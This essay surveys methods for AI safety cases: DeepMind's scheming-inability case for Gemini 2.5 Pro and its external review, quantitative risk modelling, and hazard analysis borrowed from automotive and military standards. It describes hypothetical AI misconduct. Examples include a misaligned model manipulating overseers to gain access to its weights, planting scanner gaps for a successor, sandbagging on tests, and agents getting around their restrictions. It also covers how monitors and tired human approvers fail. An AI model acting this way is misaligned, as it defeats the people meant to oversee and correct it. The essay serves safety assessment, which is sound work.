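Under Google's framework, a model below every threshold needs no further justification, because it should lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a detailed safety case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro, focusing on scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend.

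The argument's first premise is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings, and was as good as a top human at evading oversight. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on test tasks. If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming even if it is misaligned, so nobody has to prove that its aims are good.

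*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines both premises. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the published material and had little contact with Google. They praised the clear argument and the decision to publish the tests, but found that important terms were undefined. The safety case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has 185,000 employees.

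Google's tests also covered only the language model, which is one of 11 components in a plausible system the reviewers drew up. The rest include memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who approve changes. These other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, the model may learn where it is working from instructions and stored notes. A chain of harmless-looking steps may also escape notice even if the model has little skill.

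The reviewers then looked for routes to severe harm that avoid the first premise. In some of these routes, a model's actions help a later model cause harm. For example, a model that helps write security software could add a rule that makes a code scanner skip certain files, and a more capable successor could exploit the gap months later. Staff might also hand over so much work to models that nobody understands the safety systems any more, which could happen without misalignment.

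Other routes lead to harm directly. In one scenario, a coding agent changes the settings of a cloud service, a reviewer approves the change without noticing the danger, and the service fails for airlines and hospitals. The agent must be able to write code, but it doesn't need to be stealthy or know much about its situation.

In security engineering, the easiest attack path determines how feasible a threat is. Phuong and colleagues argued that one difficult path was closed. But their main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, which requires every path to be closed, including paths that a harmless mistake could open.

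Barrett and colleagues support their objection with two real failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike case is good evidence that one change can do enormous damage without stealth. The Knight Capital case is weaker because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

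For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had the ability. They considered the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on tasks like those in Google's tests, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in real use. Google had not shown that the model was trying its best. The safety case was also meant to cover immediate successors for about four months, while Google was working to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings.

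To decide how strong the evidence should be, the reviewers used ISO 26262 to rate the case by severity, exposure and controllability. They rated severity at the highest level, called exposure substantial and controllability uncertain, and concluded that a car or aircraft with a comparable profile would face the strictest requirements. They did not assign class numbers. They also used "exposure" to mean how many people and systems the model could affect, whereas car makers use it to mean the share of operating time spent in a dangerous situation.

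This is close to the original purpose of the three parameters, since an ASIL sets how rigorous development must be. The rating is less useful for choosing between safeguards, because it applies to the whole deployment and doesn't show which of the reviewers' pathways Google should close first.

The review may be too harsh in applying the standards for a decision to deploy a model, because the reviewers could not establish whether Google had used the safety case for such a decision or had meant it as research. Google may also have unpublished documents that fill some of the gaps. The objection to the first premise doesn't depend on either point.

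### When the people in charge are the target

Dassanayake and colleagues consider a misaligned AI that manipulates the employees who are supposed to oversee it. For example, it might earn a research team's trust by doing useful safety work, then ask for direct access to its own weights, supposedly to look for vulnerabilities. Their framework gives a developer three ways to argue that its AI is safe.

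In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI could not manipulate staff successfully. The developer may show that the AI fails manipulation tests even after experts have tried to bring out its full ability, or that it lacks something manipulation requires, such as an understanding of what people believe and want.

In a control argument, developers accept that the AI may be able to manipulate people but argue that safeguards would stop it. Monitors can flag suspicious conversations, and the company can restrict what the AI and employees tell each other or prepare employees to resist pressure. In a trustworthiness argument, developers argue that the AI would not try to manipulate people. Dassanayake and colleagues thought inability arguments could be enough for mid-2025 models, but they expected developers to need control arguments as models improved, and trustworthiness arguments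 once control became unreliable.

The control argument comes closest to controllability in a car. A driver may fail to react to a malfunction in time, but a misaligned AI might also try to persuade the people overseeing it not to intervene. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI can also produce more work than people can check, and that reviewers get tired of alerts and come to trust automated output. A safety case that relies on human approval therefore has to test the approvers under these conditions.

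### Putting a probability on each step

Capability thresholds leave open how much harm to expect. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that they often miss who would attack, which target they would choose and how the harm would come about. Their alternative estimates risk in numbers:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

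An attack's probability of success is the product of the probabilities of its necessary steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year at an attack with three steps. The steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so one attempt in ten succeeds. If each success costs $2 million, the expected damage is $40 million a year. If an AI model doubles the probability of the second step to 0.8 and lets each group make eight attempts a year, the expected damage rises to $160 million a year.

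Few of these numbers are available from records, so Murray and colleagues ask experts. For each step, the researchers choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and rank its tasks by difficulty. The experts estimate how likely the step is to succeed if the attacker has a model that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They can revise their answers after a group discussion. A computer draws many values from distributions based on these answers and calculates the damage for each draw, which gives a range of damage estimates.

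A single risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate the experts, and the models' estimates agreed closely with those of one of two human groups. They also gave an expert twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and the expert objected to all three. Both results are encouraging, but the second comes from one person and only tests recognising false numbers, which is easier than supplying correct ones.

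The method allows for an attacker with several options. Suppose one path into a system works 30% of the time and another 60%. If the attacker can try both independently, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.72

If the attacker can try only one path, the chance depends on how they choose. It is 0.6 if they always take the better path and 0.45 if they toss a coin. Adversarial risk analysis would calculate this choice from what the attacker wants and knows.

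Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome changes what the attacker does next, which keeps the calculation manageable but leaves out some adaptation. They also do not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although they expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work. If a defence halves the success rate and also persuades half the attackers to give up, the actual damage falls to a quarter, but the calculated damage falls only to half unless someone also revises the number of attackers.

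Murray and colleagues have so far tested the method in depth only for people who misuse AI in cyberattacks. They believe it would also suit loss of control over AI, because that too involves an actor and a sequence of steps. But loss of control has no baseline like the one for cyberattacks, where experts can start from how often people succeeded without AI. The number of actors is also hard to define when thousands of copies share the same weights. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that if they included the possibility that tests understate a model's ability, for instance because of sandbagging, that one estimate would outweigh every other number in the calculation.

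None of these methods scores an AI on the five factors of attack potential. The most similar method is from Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), which Murray and colleagues compare with their own. It identifies the bottlenecks in a cyberattack, defined as steps that take at least 10% of the attack's estimated total resources, and then measures how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Like the attack potential points table for cars, it measures effort, so both have to convert time, money and knowledge into a common unit. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because this conversion is difficult.

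### Starting from where the system operates

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that analysts cannot assess an AI system until they know where and how people will use it. She borrows a concept from self-driving cars called the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or in snow. Similarly, aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design for specific requirements, and no procedure exists for approving a vehicle for every possible use.

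Khlaaf's description for AI covers the application, the people involved, the ways into the system, the assets, and characteristics such as age or disability that may put some people at greater risk. For the train company's agent, it would list rail maintenance, the depot staff, the agent's accounts and tools, and the brake records. Analysts would look for hazards within this scope and rate each by severity and likelihood. The description serves roughly the same purpose as operational situations in ISO 26262, but Khlaaf recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for whole systems, rather than on ISO 26262.

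Khlaaf rejects methods designed for random hardware failures. Engineers can measure how often a type of component wears out, but software fails because of its design, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. She also objects to borrowing too freely from cybersecurity, which protects a system from its surroundings. An AI that harms people is a safety problem, because the surroundings need protection from the system. Some researchers had proposed ranking AI harms with security scores such as DREAD. She considers such scores subjective and points out that, like CVSS, they rate individual vulnerabilities rather than the design of the whole system.

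This objection is a good reason not to rely on a feasibility rating alone. A biased answer or an unintentional error in a brake record has no attack path, so a security analysis could miss it. The objection is weaker for an AI that works against its safeguards, because the company then has to protect its monitors and records from the AI as well as protect the public from the consequences. Khlaaf's approach allows for this case, since she treats a threat as one kind of hazard and lets security analysis inform a broader safety assessment.

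In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism of AI safety cases. They argue that AI researchers borrowed the term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power but left out much of the practice behind it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. In many AI safety cases, the argument is instead that a finished model is safe because testers found no dangerous behaviour.

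They propose that developers identify hazards early, remove them where possible, reduce the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. For chemical and biological weapons, this could mean limiting dangerous material in the training data, then training the model to refuse requests, and then adding protection against requests that still get through. Their example of a safety case groups the evidence on deceptive models by development, deployment and later use. The example shows how to organise such evidence but doesn't establish that the evidence is good enough.

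Feakins and colleagues also compare the developers' capability levels to safety integrity levels, the general form of the ASIL. Both require stricter work as the danger grows. But engineers derive an integrity level by assessing the risk of a particular hazard, whereas an AI developer sets a capability level by what a model can do. A model would have the same capability level whether a company used it for brake records or for birthday cards.

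### Where the approaches part

The methods differ most in how they treat probabilities. Murray and colleagues value numerical estimates because events can show that an estimate is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, somebody has to revise it. Khlaaf regards the likelihood of AI failures as an open problem. Barrett and colleagues decline to put numbers on Google's evidence because the inputs would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. A range of probabilities seems defensible for cyberattacks by people, since it can be checked against past attacks. For sabotage by a misaligned model, such a range would depend almost entirely on opinion about the model's aims and hidden abilities.

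A model's inability avoids that problem only if someone can establish it. Barrett and colleagues doubt that behavioural tests alone can do this when the stakes are high, and the argument weakens with every new tool or better model. The train company could more easily defend a narrower claim, such as that its agent cannot change brake records because it has no account with permission to do so. It could then ask testers to try to change them through the agent. This claim is as much about the records system as about the agent, so it is closer to a feasibility rating than to a general claim about what a model can do. It still has to hold for a model that is good at breaking into systems.

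Operating conditions are easiest to define for a company that deploys an AI for a particular job, because it can list the AI's tasks, tools and permissions. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use, which is a practical reason to test for abilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere. The deploying company also has to enforce the limits it sets. Some of the agents in the 2026 incidents found ways around their restrictions, whereas a self-driving car doesn't look for a way onto roads outside its operating conditions.
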